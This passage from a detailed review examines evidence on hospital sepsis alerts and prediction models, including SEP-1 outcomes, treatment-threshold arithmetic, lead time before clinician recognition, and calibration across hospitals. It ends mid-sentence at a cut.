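SEP-1 is a closer test of what alerts are supposed to achieve, because it has pushed hospitals across the United States to find sepsis sooner and complete the bundle since October 2015. In *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) followed 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals from 2013 to 2017. They identified patients from blood culture orders, vital signs and laboratory results to avoid shifts in billing codes.

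Lactate testing rose from 55% of patients to 77%, with a jump when SEP-1 began. The share of patients who died or went to hospice care was 20.3% before SEP-1 and 20.4% after. A hospital that counted only in-hospital deaths would have recorded an improvement, from 14.0% to 13.2%, but discharges to hospice rose from 6.3% to 7.2%.

The same study weakens one criticism of SEP-1. Ford and colleagues write that the measure has been associated with greater use of broad-spectrum antibiotics. Use of drugs active against *Pseudomonas*, a common target of broad-spectrum treatment, did rise from 28% of patients to 40%, but the rise began before SEP-1, and Rhee's team found no change in level or trend when the measure took effect. SEP-1 may have helped sustain the rise, and some hospitals may have prepared for the measure in advance, but these data don't show that it caused the increase.

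Supporters of SEP-1 point to studies in which patients who received the full bundle survived more often. Among the big studies, the one with the largest benefit analyzed about 246,000 Medicare patients and found that mortality was 5.7 percentage points lower with compliant care. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this study and 16 others. Five of the 12 studies that compared patients who did and didn't receive the bundle found a benefit in at least some patients. Only one of the other five, which compared periods before and after SEP-1, found a benefit, and it didn't account for the existing trend in mortality. All 17 studies were observational, and the reviewers judged none of them to be at low risk of bias. Two of the reviewers, Shamim Nemati and Gabriel Wardi, helped develop COMPOSER, whose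 evaluation counted a rise in bundle compliance as a success.

The chart review of 590 patients shows how compliance can look protective before adjustment. Patients who received the full bundle had 40% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.60), but the odds ratio rose to 0.71 after adjustment for age and other illnesses, to 0.86 after adding severity, and to 1.08 after adding details found only by reading the chart, such as confusion or an urgent bedside procedure. The final interval ran from 0.61 to 1.91, so a real benefit remains possible. Rhee and colleagues also found that late antibiotics were the reason for only 16.5% of the patients whose care failed the measure, while 31% had not received the full volume of fluid in time. Studies of bundle compliance therefore provide little evidence about the speed of antibiotics.

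### What the extra treatment does

Antibiotics harm a substantial share of hospital patients who take them. Tamma and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Adverse Events With Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Patients*, followed 1,488 adults at Johns Hopkins and found that 20% had at least one side effect attributable to the drugs, such as kidney damage, abnormal blood counts or diarrhea. The rate was about the same among patients who had not needed antibiotics. Most of these effects are treatable, but some are not trivial, including infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that flourishes when antibiotics kill its competitors. Hallie Prescott, lead author of the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, says in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* that doctors had not really considered the off-target effects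 of antibiotics, and that depleting healthy gut bacteria is associated with worse outcomes.

Hospitals also tend to use broader antibiotics than the infection turns out to require. *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis* covered 6.3 million adults admitted to 241 US hospitals between 2017 and 2021. Suspected sepsis accounted for half of all use of two groups of antibiotics, those for resistant staphylococci (MRSA) and those for *Pseudomonas*. Laboratories found a resistant organism in only 9.5% of the suspected sepsis cases treated with these drugs. The true share was probably higher because cultures miss many infections, and doctors choosing the first dose cannot know which patients have a resistant organism. But most of the other patients could presumably have had a narrower drug.

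Antibiotic resistance is harder to attribute to any one patient. It contributes to nearly five million deaths a year worldwide, according to figures that Ford and colleagues cite, and sepsis treatment in hospitals accounts for an unknown part of that. The patient who receives the antibiotic gets any benefit, but much of the harm falls on people who catch resistant infections later.

Some of the evidence on fluids comes from goal-directed trials such as ProMISe, in which patients on the protocol received more fluids, vasoactive drugs and transfusions. They then needed more days of circulatory support and stayed longer in intensive care, and their mortality was no lower. The trial cannot separate the effect of the fluids from that of the rest of the protocol. Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026), in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice*, report that the fixed initial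 fluid volume is still disputed because patients differ and some may develop fluid overload.

### How likely must sepsis be before treatment pays?

A standard rule from medical decision-making puts the benefits and harms together. Let p be the probability that a patient has sepsis, B the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment does more good than harm on average when

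p × B > (1 − p) × H,

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

If the harm of treating a patient without sepsis equals the benefit of treating one with it, doctors should treat when sepsis is more likely than not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, they should treat when the probability of sepsis is above 10%.

For an alert, B should be the benefit of treating sepsis now instead of after some tests, which is much smaller than the benefit of treating it instead of never treating it. Suppose the tests take two hours. If 10% of patients with sepsis but no shock die, and each hour of delay raises the odds of death by 3%, treating at once prevents about 5 deaths per 1,000 of these patients. If 40% of patients with septic shock die, and each hour of delay raises the odds by 7%, treating at once prevents about 32 deaths per 1,000.

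Nobody has measured H well, so the table uses two guesses. Treating 1,000 patients without sepsis does as much total harm as one death in the first guess and three deaths in the second.

| | Harm equal to 1 death per 1,000 | Harm equal to 3 deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis without shock (B = 5 per 1,000) | Treat above 17% | Treat above 38% |
| Septic shock (B = 32 per 1,000) | Treat above 3% | Treat above 9% |

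The hypothetical score in the example of 10,000 visits had a PPV of 20%, and version 2 of Epic's model had PPVs of 13% to 26%. For a patient in shock, even the lowest of these is enough to justify immediate treatment. For a patient without shock, a PPV of 20% is just high enough under the lower guess about harm and much too low under the higher one. The data are also consistent with a two-hour delay having no effect on patients without shock. If so, B is zero and no alert could justify treating them before the tests are back.

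These PPVs also count sepsis at any later point in the stay. In the Epic study, only 1% to 4% of high scores came within the four hours before sepsis, which is below both thresholds for patients without shock. But a patient with pneumonia and no organ failure counts as a false alarm, even though that patient also needs antibiotics, if less urgently. Treating such a patient early does little harm, so the thresholds for a real mix of flagged patients should be somewhat lower than the table suggests.

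### Checking the patient before treating

Supporters of alerts can accept this arithmetic and reply that nobody should give antibiotics because of a score alone. An alert can instead send a nurse or doctor to the bedside, as Duke's system does. By the same formula, that visit is worth making even when the chance of sepsis is low, because a few minutes' examination does the patient almost no harm.

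The examination also raises the probability of sepsis among the patients who are treated. In the same example, the score flagged 240 patients with sepsis and 970 without. Suppose that a clinician's assessment correctly identifies 90% of the patients with sepsis and rules it out in 80% of those without. Staff would then treat 216 patients with sepsis and 194 without, so the probability of sepsis among those treated would be 53%, above every threshold in the table. This would require 1,210 assessments, and the clinician would wrongly clear 24 patients with sepsis, some of whom would be reassessed later.

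This reply works only if staff feel free to decide against treatment. SEP-1's three-hour deadline for antibiotics makes that harder, and Medicare has now added the measure to a program that ties 2% of hospitals' inpatient payments to performance. Ford and colleagues argue that risk scores could relieve some of the pressure. The system could record a low score as the reason for watching a patient instead of treating, and they want Medicare to allow this. The idea is attractive, but a score must meet a higher standard to justify withholding treatment than to trigger an alert. A doctor who withholds antibiotics because of a low score needs to know how often such patients turn out to have sepsis, and widely used scores miss a substantial share of cases.

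Hospitals could also screen for sepsis without software. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* describes bedside screening by nurses as a "back-to-basics" alternative for hospitals disappointed by automated alerts. The nurse assesses the patient as part of the screening, but cannot repeat it every 15 minutes for every patient.

### The 2026 guidelines

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 guidelines base the urgency of antibiotics on how likely sepsis is and whether the patient is in shock, much as the threshold formula would. In the guidelines, "recommend" is stronger than "suggest".

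| Patient | Antibiotics | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Shock, with sepsis possible, probable or definite | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour of recognition | Recommend |
| No shock, sepsis probable or definite | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour of recognition | Recommend |
| No shock, sepsis possible | Investigate rapidly, then treat within 3 hours of first suspicion if concern persists | Suggest |
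| No shock, infection unlikely | Defer and monitor closely | Suggest |

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign rates the evidence behind all four rows as very low certainty. It rates the evidence for screening as moderate certainty, and recommends that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients as part of a wider improvement program. With low certainty, it suggests a "sepsis huddle" after a positive screen, in which a team meets at the bedside to discuss the diagnosis and speed up treatment. It also suggests antibiotics in the ambulance, but only for patients with low blood pressure and probable or definite sepsis who are more than an hour from medical evaluation in a hospital. The Dutch trial included a much broader group.

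Critics and guideline writers now agree about patients who only possibly have sepsis, but they agree less about probable sepsis without shock. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* recounts that the IDSA declined to support the one-hour target in the campaign's 2016 guidelines because an hour might be too short to investigate properly. The 2026 version keeps that target for probable sepsis. *The evolution of sepsis care* (Rahmel, Siegler and colleagues, 2026) describes the change since 2021 as finer sorting by risk, with more caution when infection is unlikely, rather than a general push for speed.

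The recommendations don't define "possible" and "probable" as percentages. An alert with a PPV of 20% surely makes sepsis no more than possible, so a patient without shock would need rapid investigation, and clinicians would have up to three hours to decide. The recommendations also don't specify whether sepsis is "first suspected" when an alert fires. If a hospital decides that it is, the three hours start with every alert, including false ones.

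None of the screening tools named in the guidelines is a machine-learning score. Azevedo and colleagues, two of whom helped write the guidelines or the research priorities behind them, expect that future recommendations may include predictive models as aids to clinical judgment, once prospective studies have validated them.

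## Does the score find sepsis before clinicians do?

An alert can speed up treatment only if it reaches staff before they suspect sepsis themselves. A score that crosses the threshold because a doctor has just ordered cultures or antibiotics only reflects a suspicion the doctor already had.

Many evaluations would still count that alert as early, because they measure from when the patient meets the written definition of sepsis. Doctors usually act before that. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that in 85% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan's hospital, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the definition. The median order times for antibiotics, cultures and lactate were 43 to 55 minutes before the patient met it.

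### Discarding the late scores

Kamran's team re-evaluated version 1 of Epic's model on 77,582 hospitalizations between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis, defined by a combination of the CDC and SEP-1 criteria, occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). The team took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs. The strictest cut-off was the time of the first order of any of the four kinds, which they treated as the moment clinicians recognized sepsis.

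| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 6 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first antibiotic or fluid order | 0.55 | – | – |
| Before the first blood culture order | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Before the first lactate or culture order | 0.49 | – | – |
| Before the first order of any of the four kinds | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

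In the last row, PPV is about the same as the share of all hospitalizations that involved sepsis. Patients the model flagged before anyone had acted were therefore about as likely to develop sepsis as the average hospitalized patient.

One explanation is that version 1 relied on doctors' orders, including antibiotics, and lost that information when the researchers discarded the later scores. But it also had less information of every kind. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of clinician recognition, compared with 79 on meeting the definition. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. The simple model never used orders, so losing them can't explain its drop. By this rough comparison,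 more than half of Epic's drop came from evaluating the model earlier in the stay, and the rest from losing the information in doctors' orders.

An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than chance, which is odd for a model that uses vital signs. The likely reason is that patients with sepsis had less time to produce a high score. Half of them met the definition within five hours, and most had an order before that. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, and the analysis appears to have used their highest score from the whole stay. The 0.47 may therefore understate the model's accuracy. The sensitivity of 20% doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on patients with sepsis. In four out of five cases, staff acted before the model flagged anything.

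### Two sets of figures from one study

Accounts of this study report two different falls in AUROC, and both are correct. Some give a fall from 0.62, for scores before the patient met the sepsis definition, to 0.47, for scores before any of the four orders. Others start at 87% for all scores up to discharge, then give 62%, and end at 53% for scores before a blood culture order. They leave out the 0.47 from the strictest test.

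The percentages come from a University of Michigan news release, which described the 87% as how often the model correctly identified a high-risk patient. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* repeats the figures as shares of cases (with 63% for the middle one). The model flagged much smaller shares of septic patients: 79% with all scores, 38% before they met the definition of sepsis and 20% before any order. The middle figure covers the time before patients met the definition, when most clinicians had already acted, but the viewpoint wrongly describes it as the time before clinicians suspected sepsis.

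### Two county emergency departments

In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested version 1 of the model at two county emergency departments in Houston, where it was sending live pop-up alerts. They studied all 145,885 adult visits in 2023, of which 5,433 (3.7%) involved sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. They dated onset from the rise in the patient's SOFA score.

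Within six hours of an alert, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. The sensitivity depends heavily on how the researchers counted alerts at the wrong time:

- In 550 visits, sepsis followed within six hours of the alert.
- In 1,703 visits, the patient had both an alert and sepsis, but outside that window.
- In 3,180 visits, the patient had sepsis and no alert.

The 14.7% sensitivity is 550 divided by the sum of the first and last groups. It leaves out the middle group, whose alerts count as false alarms. Counting those visits as misses would lower sensitivity to 10%, and counting an alert at any time during the visit as a detection would raise it to 41%.

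Half of the 2,253 alerts for septic patients came after onset, so the median lead time was zero. The paper's other timing figures are harder to use because it reports that the remaining 1,126 alerts came within six hours before sepsis, but its accuracy table gives 550, and it does not explain the difference.

The set-up also made a long lead time unlikely. The pop-up appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, so the measured delay includes the time until the chart was opened. In an emergency department, the SOFA score often jumps when the first blood results arrive, and the same results raise Epic's score. If one creatinine result causes both the alert and the recorded onset, the lead time will be close to zero however good the model is.

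The researchers compared the model with a simulated random alert and stressed that the two had similar specificity, as any two alerts that rarely go off would. The random alert had a PPV of only 0.4%, so the model was clearly better than chance at identifying sepsis. But for half the septic patients it flagged, the alert came too late to serve as a warning.

### How taking the highest score changes the result

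At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.86 for version 2 when they counted each patient once and 0.62 when they evaluated scores throughout the stay. An example with four invented patients shows how the same scores can give such different results.

| Patient | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 12 | 8 | 34 | 15 | 11 | Sepsis at hour 7 |
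| B | 9 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 29 | 17 | Sepsis at hour 7 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 13 | 7 | | | Home after hour 4 |
| D | 16 | 24 | 18 | 6 | | | Home after hour 4 |

Suppose the threshold is 25 and the evaluation uses a four-hour prediction window. It counts each patient once, using the highest score in the four hours before sepsis for A and B (34 and 29) and the highest score of the whole stay for C and D (20 and 24). Both septic patients score higher than both of the others, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.0, and every patient flagged at the threshold has sepsis.

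Each of the 20 scores can be graded on whether sepsis followed within four hours. By that standard, the eight scores for A and B from hour 3 onward should be higher than the other 12. Pairing each of the eight with each of the 12 gives 96 pairs, and the score that should be higher is higher in 53 of them, so the AUROC is 0.55. Only two of the eight reach the threshold, so sensitivity is 25%. Two earlier scores also reach it and count as false alarms, so the PPV is 50%.

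Muting makes this worse. If the software sends no further alerts for four hours after each one, A's alert at hour 1 suppresses the alert for the 34 and B's alert at hour 2 suppresses the alert for the 29, leaving only the two alerts that count as false. Something similar may have happened at Tufts, where 13.6% of scores from the first two hours of a stay reached the threshold, compared with only 1.7% to 2.9% of later scores.

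Those early alerts may still be useful. A nurse who examined patient A at hour 1 might have found an infection six hours before sepsis began.

A patient's highest score also depends on how long the software monitors them. If C had stayed for four days and scored 36 once by chance, C would have outranked both septic patients, and the per-patient AUROC would have dropped from 1.0 to 0.5. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. When the researchers shortened the records of patients without sepsis to match the time septic patients had spent in intensive care before onset, the AUROC based on highest scores rose by 0.08.

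The bias can raise or lower the per-patient AUROC. At Tufts, most patients without sepsis went home within hours, which probably raised it. In the Michigan study, most such patients stayed for days, which probably lowered it. Comparing the 0.86 with the 0.47 therefore exaggerates how much better version 2 is.

### Version 2 before clinicians act

Wong and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested both versions on the same patients. When they counted only scores from before clinicians recognized sepsis, version 2's AUROC fell by at most 0.03, while version 1's fell further. They also used each patient's highest score, and many of their patients without sepsis had short stays, so version 2's absolute figures may be too high. But this applies to both versions, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

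The evidence from Mass General Brigham is weaker than it first appears. Dutta and colleagues applied Kamran's method to version 2, discarding scores after the first culture or antibiotic order, and reported no significant loss of performance before clinician recognition. But their main analysis already stopped at the onset of Sepsis-3, which they dated from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so the method could remove very few additional scores.

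The researchers ran a more informative test using only scores from before the first lactate order. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes PPV across thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This rise suggests that the analysis had narrowed to sicker patients, among whom sepsis is more common and harder to pick out. If so, the model's performance may have fallen less than the AUROC implies, but the result does not show that version 2 is independent of doctors' suspicions.

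### Lead time before what?

Lead time depends on which event it is measured to. At Mass General Brigham, the same model applied to the same patients' records had a median lead time of 1.4 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3 and 4.5 hours under SEP-1, using the best-balanced threshold for each definition.

A score that flags patients several hours before they meet the definition of sepsis may still lag behind clinicians if the definition dates sepsis late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centers, who read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). By that standard, version 2's median lead times of 1.9 hours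 at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth would be too short. However, clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a short vignette than when working on a busy ward, and the survey used only eight cases.

Very long lead times are suspect for a different reason. Do and colleagues argue that an alarm more than 12 hours before sepsis is unlikely to prompt any specific treatment. They tested their model up to 100 hours ahead, expecting it to fail, but its AUROC stayed above chance on the American intensive care data used to develop it. This suggests that the model was partly detecting patients who were very ill in general.

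At Tufts, 650 septic patients had an early alert, with a median lead time of two hours. Another 399 had no alert before onset.

### Patients whose sepsis nobody recognized

An alert could help most when staff would otherwise miss the sepsis entirely. Most of these studies cannot count those patients as sepsis cases, because their definitions require a culture and antibiotics, or antibiotics alone in the Berlin data. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study includes no untreated cases.

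If the records count only sepsis that staff recognized, a more useful model can look worse than a less useful one. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and staff recognize 90 of them. Model X flags 54 of the 90 and none of the other 10. Model Y flags the same 54 and 8 of the other 10. The records label the 10 unrecognized patients "not sepsis", so both models appear to have a sensitivity of 60%, and Y appears to have eight more false alarms. An evaluation based on these records would favor X, although only Y found patients whom staff had missed.

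Kamran's definition is a partial exception, since 228 of the 3,766 septic patients (6%) had none of the four orders. These 228 may be the closest available group to patients whose sepsis nobody recognized, but the main results do not show how often the model flagged them.

The same gap affects training, and Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) describe in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* how it can reinforce itself. If two groups of 100 patients each have 30 true cases, and doctors test 90% of one group and 50% of the other regardless of who is sick, the records will show about 27 cases in the first group and 15 in the second. A model trained on these records can learn that the second group has about half the risk, if something in the data distinguishes the groups. Staff who trust its scores may then test that group even less.

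Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a statistical correction. Their method first trains a model on tested patients only and uses it to estimate the probability of disease in everyone else. It then retrains the model on all the patients, allowing for how likely doctors were to test each one, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The retraining step assumes that

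probability of a recorded case = probability of disease × probability of a test.

A patient with a 30% risk and a 50% chance of being tested should therefore be recorded as a case 15% of the time. In simulated data, and in a sepsis task that combined real patient records with simulated testing decisions, the method narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups without lowering overall accuracy. But it cannot learn about kinds of patients whom doctors never test. The basic version also assumes that a test shows whether the patient has the disease, which a blood culture often fails to do in sepsis.

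Nobody knows how many patients fall into this gap. *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis* (Kwok, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and found error rates in adults from 0.6% to 86.2%, depending largely on how each study defined an error. In one study, emergency departments failed to recognize sepsis in 33% of presentations. Most of the studies looked back at patients eventually identified as septic, so they measure late recognition better than they measure cases that nobody ever found.

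It is also unclear how much these patients would gain from an alert. In one large emergency department study, 10.4% of patients died when staff recognized their sepsis and 2.3% died when staff did not, probably because mild cases are easier to miss. In another study, by contrast, 25.5% of patients died after late recognition and 10.3% after early recognition, but the late group was also sicker. Some patients with unrecognized sepsis probably recover without treatment for it, while others may die because they are not treated.

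## Does a score mean the same thing in another hospital?

A score that finds sepsis early in one hospital may mislead staff in another. A predicted risk of 30% that is accurate in the first hospital can be more than twice the true risk in the second, just because sepsis is rarer there.

### Moving a 30% risk to a hospital with less sepsis

Suppose a model is well calibrated in a hospital where 6% of patients have sepsis, and it gives one patient a risk of 30%. A second hospital, where 2% of patients have sepsis, installs the same model. The true risk of a similar patient there is easier to find using odds, the probability of sepsis divided by the probability of no sepsis.

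1. In the first hospital, the average patient's odds are 0.06 / 0.94 = 0.064.
2. A risk of 30% means odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429, so this patient's signs and test results multiplied the average odds by 6.7.
3. In the second hospital, the average odds are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. The same findings multiply them by 6.7, to 0.137.
4. Converted back into a probability, that is 0.137 / 1.137, or about 12%.

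The software in the second hospital still displays 30%, although the actual risk there is 12%. At 30%, a doctor might reasonably give antibiotics at once to a patient without shock, but 12% is below both treatment thresholds worked out earlier for such patients. The displayed risk can also be too low. In a hospital where 12% of patients have sepsis, the same findings would mean a risk of about 48%.

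The AUROC is the same in all three hospitals, as in the example of 10,000 visits. Correcting a logistic model from the first hospital for use in the second is easy, and only requires subtracting 1.14 from the constant b₀. Every other coefficient stays the same.

Hospitals also differ in the patients they treat, which the discussion so far has left out by assuming that only the sepsis rate varies. A creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL is alarming in a healthy 40-year-old but routine on a kidney ward. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services within one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Part of that gap may reflect patient numbers, because associations reach statistical significance less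 often in small services. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent association in all nine services.

Hospitals also differ in how they record data, so a model that relies on how often staff order tests can fail at another hospital. COMPOSER was designed to avoid this problem. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, found that results can shift even between slightly different versions of the Sepsis-3 definition.

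A model can rank patients well in a new hospital and still give inaccurate probabilities. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model built for primary care and also tested on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital. Its AUROC there was 0.84, but 1.5 times as many patients had sepsis as the model predicted. A likely reason is that sepsis was more common among these patients (37%) than in primary care.

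### A locally trained model that still reads too high

A hospital could try to avoid these problems by training the model on its own patients. Mass General Brigham did that with version 2 of Epic's model, then ran it at nine hospitals from March to August 2024 without showing staff the scores. Dutta and colleagues graded each of the 198,494 visits by its highest score before sepsis or discharge.

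| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at the best-balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted risk and the observed frequency, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. An error of 0.05, or five percentage points, is large when only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. Software that gave every patient a risk of zero would be useless, yet its error would be only 0.029.

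The error is smallest under the definition that counts the most cases and largest under the one that counts the fewest, as expected if the scores are too high under all three. Part of the excess may come from the evaluation method, since using each visit's highest score favors overestimates. Regardless of the cause, staff cannot read a score of 60 as a 60% risk. Even at high thresholds that few patients reached, the PPV never exceeded 50%.

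At the best-balanced Sepsis-3 threshold of 9, the model flagged 21.2% of all visits, or about 42,000, and caught some 4,800 cases. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18, at which the model flagged 35.7% of them and caught 69.4% of the sepsis cases, with a PPV of 19.5%.

The model also ranked patients less well where they were sicker. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Within the emergency department, it fell from 0.95 among "less urgent" patients, of whom 0.1% had sepsis, to 0.74 among those needing immediate care, of whom 18.2% had sepsis. When almost everyone has a fast heart rate and abnormal blood results, those signs no longer separate the septic patients from the rest.

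When the team discarded scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order, the AUROC was unchanged under Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event and slightly lower under SEP-1. This check removed few scores under Sepsis-3, however. The AUROC fell to 0.75 when the team kept only scores from before the first lactate order.

The nine hospitals used the same model, and its AUROC barely varied: 0.88 at the academic centers, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. But the sepsis rate was 3.9% at the academic centers and 0.9% at the critical access hospitals. If the hospitals differed only in that rate, a score that meant a 30% risk of sepsis at an academic center would mean a risk of about 9% at a critical access hospital. A health system that checked only the AUROC would conclude that the model worked equally well everywhere.

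### Nine hospitals, one fixed formula

Elsewhere, even the ranking of patients by risk has not transferred from one hospital to another. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) tested version 1 of Epic's model on more than 800,000 visits between January 2020 and June 2022 at nine hospitals in one network, all using the same formula, in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's results from the researchers.

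| Hospital | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

If the hospitals had differed only in their sepsis rates, the AUROC would have been about the same in all nine. Adjusting the constant b₀ could not help hospital A, where the model ranked patients barely better than chance.

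According to the University of Michigan summary of the study, the researchers think results were poorer where sepsis was more common because sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other illness in sicker patients. But the table is only weak evidence of a link with sepsis rates, because hospitals A and B account for most of it. Among the other seven, the AUROC has little relation to the sepsis rate. A and B may share some other feature, such as the larger numbers of cancer patients that the researchers also linked to poor performance. The researchers concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, but those hospitals also tend to have less sepsis, which lowers the PPV.

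Across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, version 2 also ranked patients better where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department, even though each system had trained its own copy. It did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where 71.5% and 60.3% of cases began there, and worse at Michigan and Oregon, where the shares were 38.9% and 44.2%. Sepsis that develops during a hospital stay, in a patient already ill from something else, is probably harder to predict.

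A fixed formula's performance doesn't have to vary between hospitals as much as version 1's did. *COMBIO* (2026) tested one formula made from routine blood tests in 125 hospitals with intensive care units. The median AUROC for sepsis was 0.72, and half of the hospitals fell between 0.69 and 0.75. All the patients were in intensive care and had every required test, so the hospitals were more alike than the nine in the Epic study.

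### Sepsis Watch moves from Duke to Ohio

Duke's model, Sepsis Watch, had a better result when it was used elsewhere. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied it to 205,005 visits from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Duke had trained the model on patients from 2014 and 2015. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives results for each department, two of which are attached to hospitals and two of which stand alone.

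| | Akron City | Barberton | Green (standalone) | Wadsworth (standalone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.928 |
| Sensitivity with PPV fixed at 20% | 76.2% | 70.9% | 27.0% | 61.2% |
| PPV with sensitivity fixed at 60% | 23.9% | 23.1% | 16.3% | 20.1% |

The Green department had the highest AUROC but the worst trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. For one alert in five to be correct there, the hospital would have to miss almost three-quarters of sepsis cases. Valan and colleagues say the model's performance varied little between sites, which fits the first row of the table but not the second.

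Still, the model continued to rank patients well six years later and in another state, without retraining. Several features of the test made that easier. The researchers used Duke's own sepsis criteria, so the definition of sepsis stayed the same. All the patients came through emergency departments, where version 2 of Epic's model also ranks patients best. The analysis left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival. It is hard to say how much performance the model lost, because the preprint cites AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.94 for it at Duke.

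The test provides less evidence about calibration because the researchers set a separate threshold for each department using that department's own results. A hospital installing the model for the first time could not do this. The researchers included the model's developers at Duke and staff of a company, Cohere Med.

*Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (2021) reports a clearer drop in performance. Its models had an average AUROC of 0.847 at the centers whose data they were trained on and 0.761 at other centers.

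### When the patients change

A score can also become less accurate within the same hospital if the hospital changes and the software does not, which statisticians call drift. During the first wave of COVID-19, daily alerts from Epic's version 1 rose by 43% at a threshold of 6 while the number of patients fell by 35%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained about the number.

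Some of those extra alerts may have been reasonable, because hospitals had canceled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Alert counts alone cannot show whether the model had become less accurate or had correctly scored a sicker group of patients.

At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve weekly and found no drift. Their study lasted less than six months, and no comparable shock occurred during that time.

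### When the alerts change the records

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a hospital and 40 of them would develop sepsis if nobody saw an alert. The model flags 100 patients, including 30 of the 40. Its true positive predictive value (PPV) is 30% and its true sensitivity is 75%.

Now staff act on the alerts and treat the flagged patients early, and 15 of the 30 never develop organ failure. The records then contain 15 cases of sepsis among the 100 flagged patients and 10 among everyone else, so the measured PPV is 15% and the measured sensitivity is 60%. The model hasn't changed, and early treatment prompted by its alerts prevented 15 cases, but a hospital checking its accuracy might switch it off.

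Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this problem for predictive models in general. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the records understated sensitivity by about 40% and PPV by about 65%, in relative terms. Their correction adds the prevented cases back:

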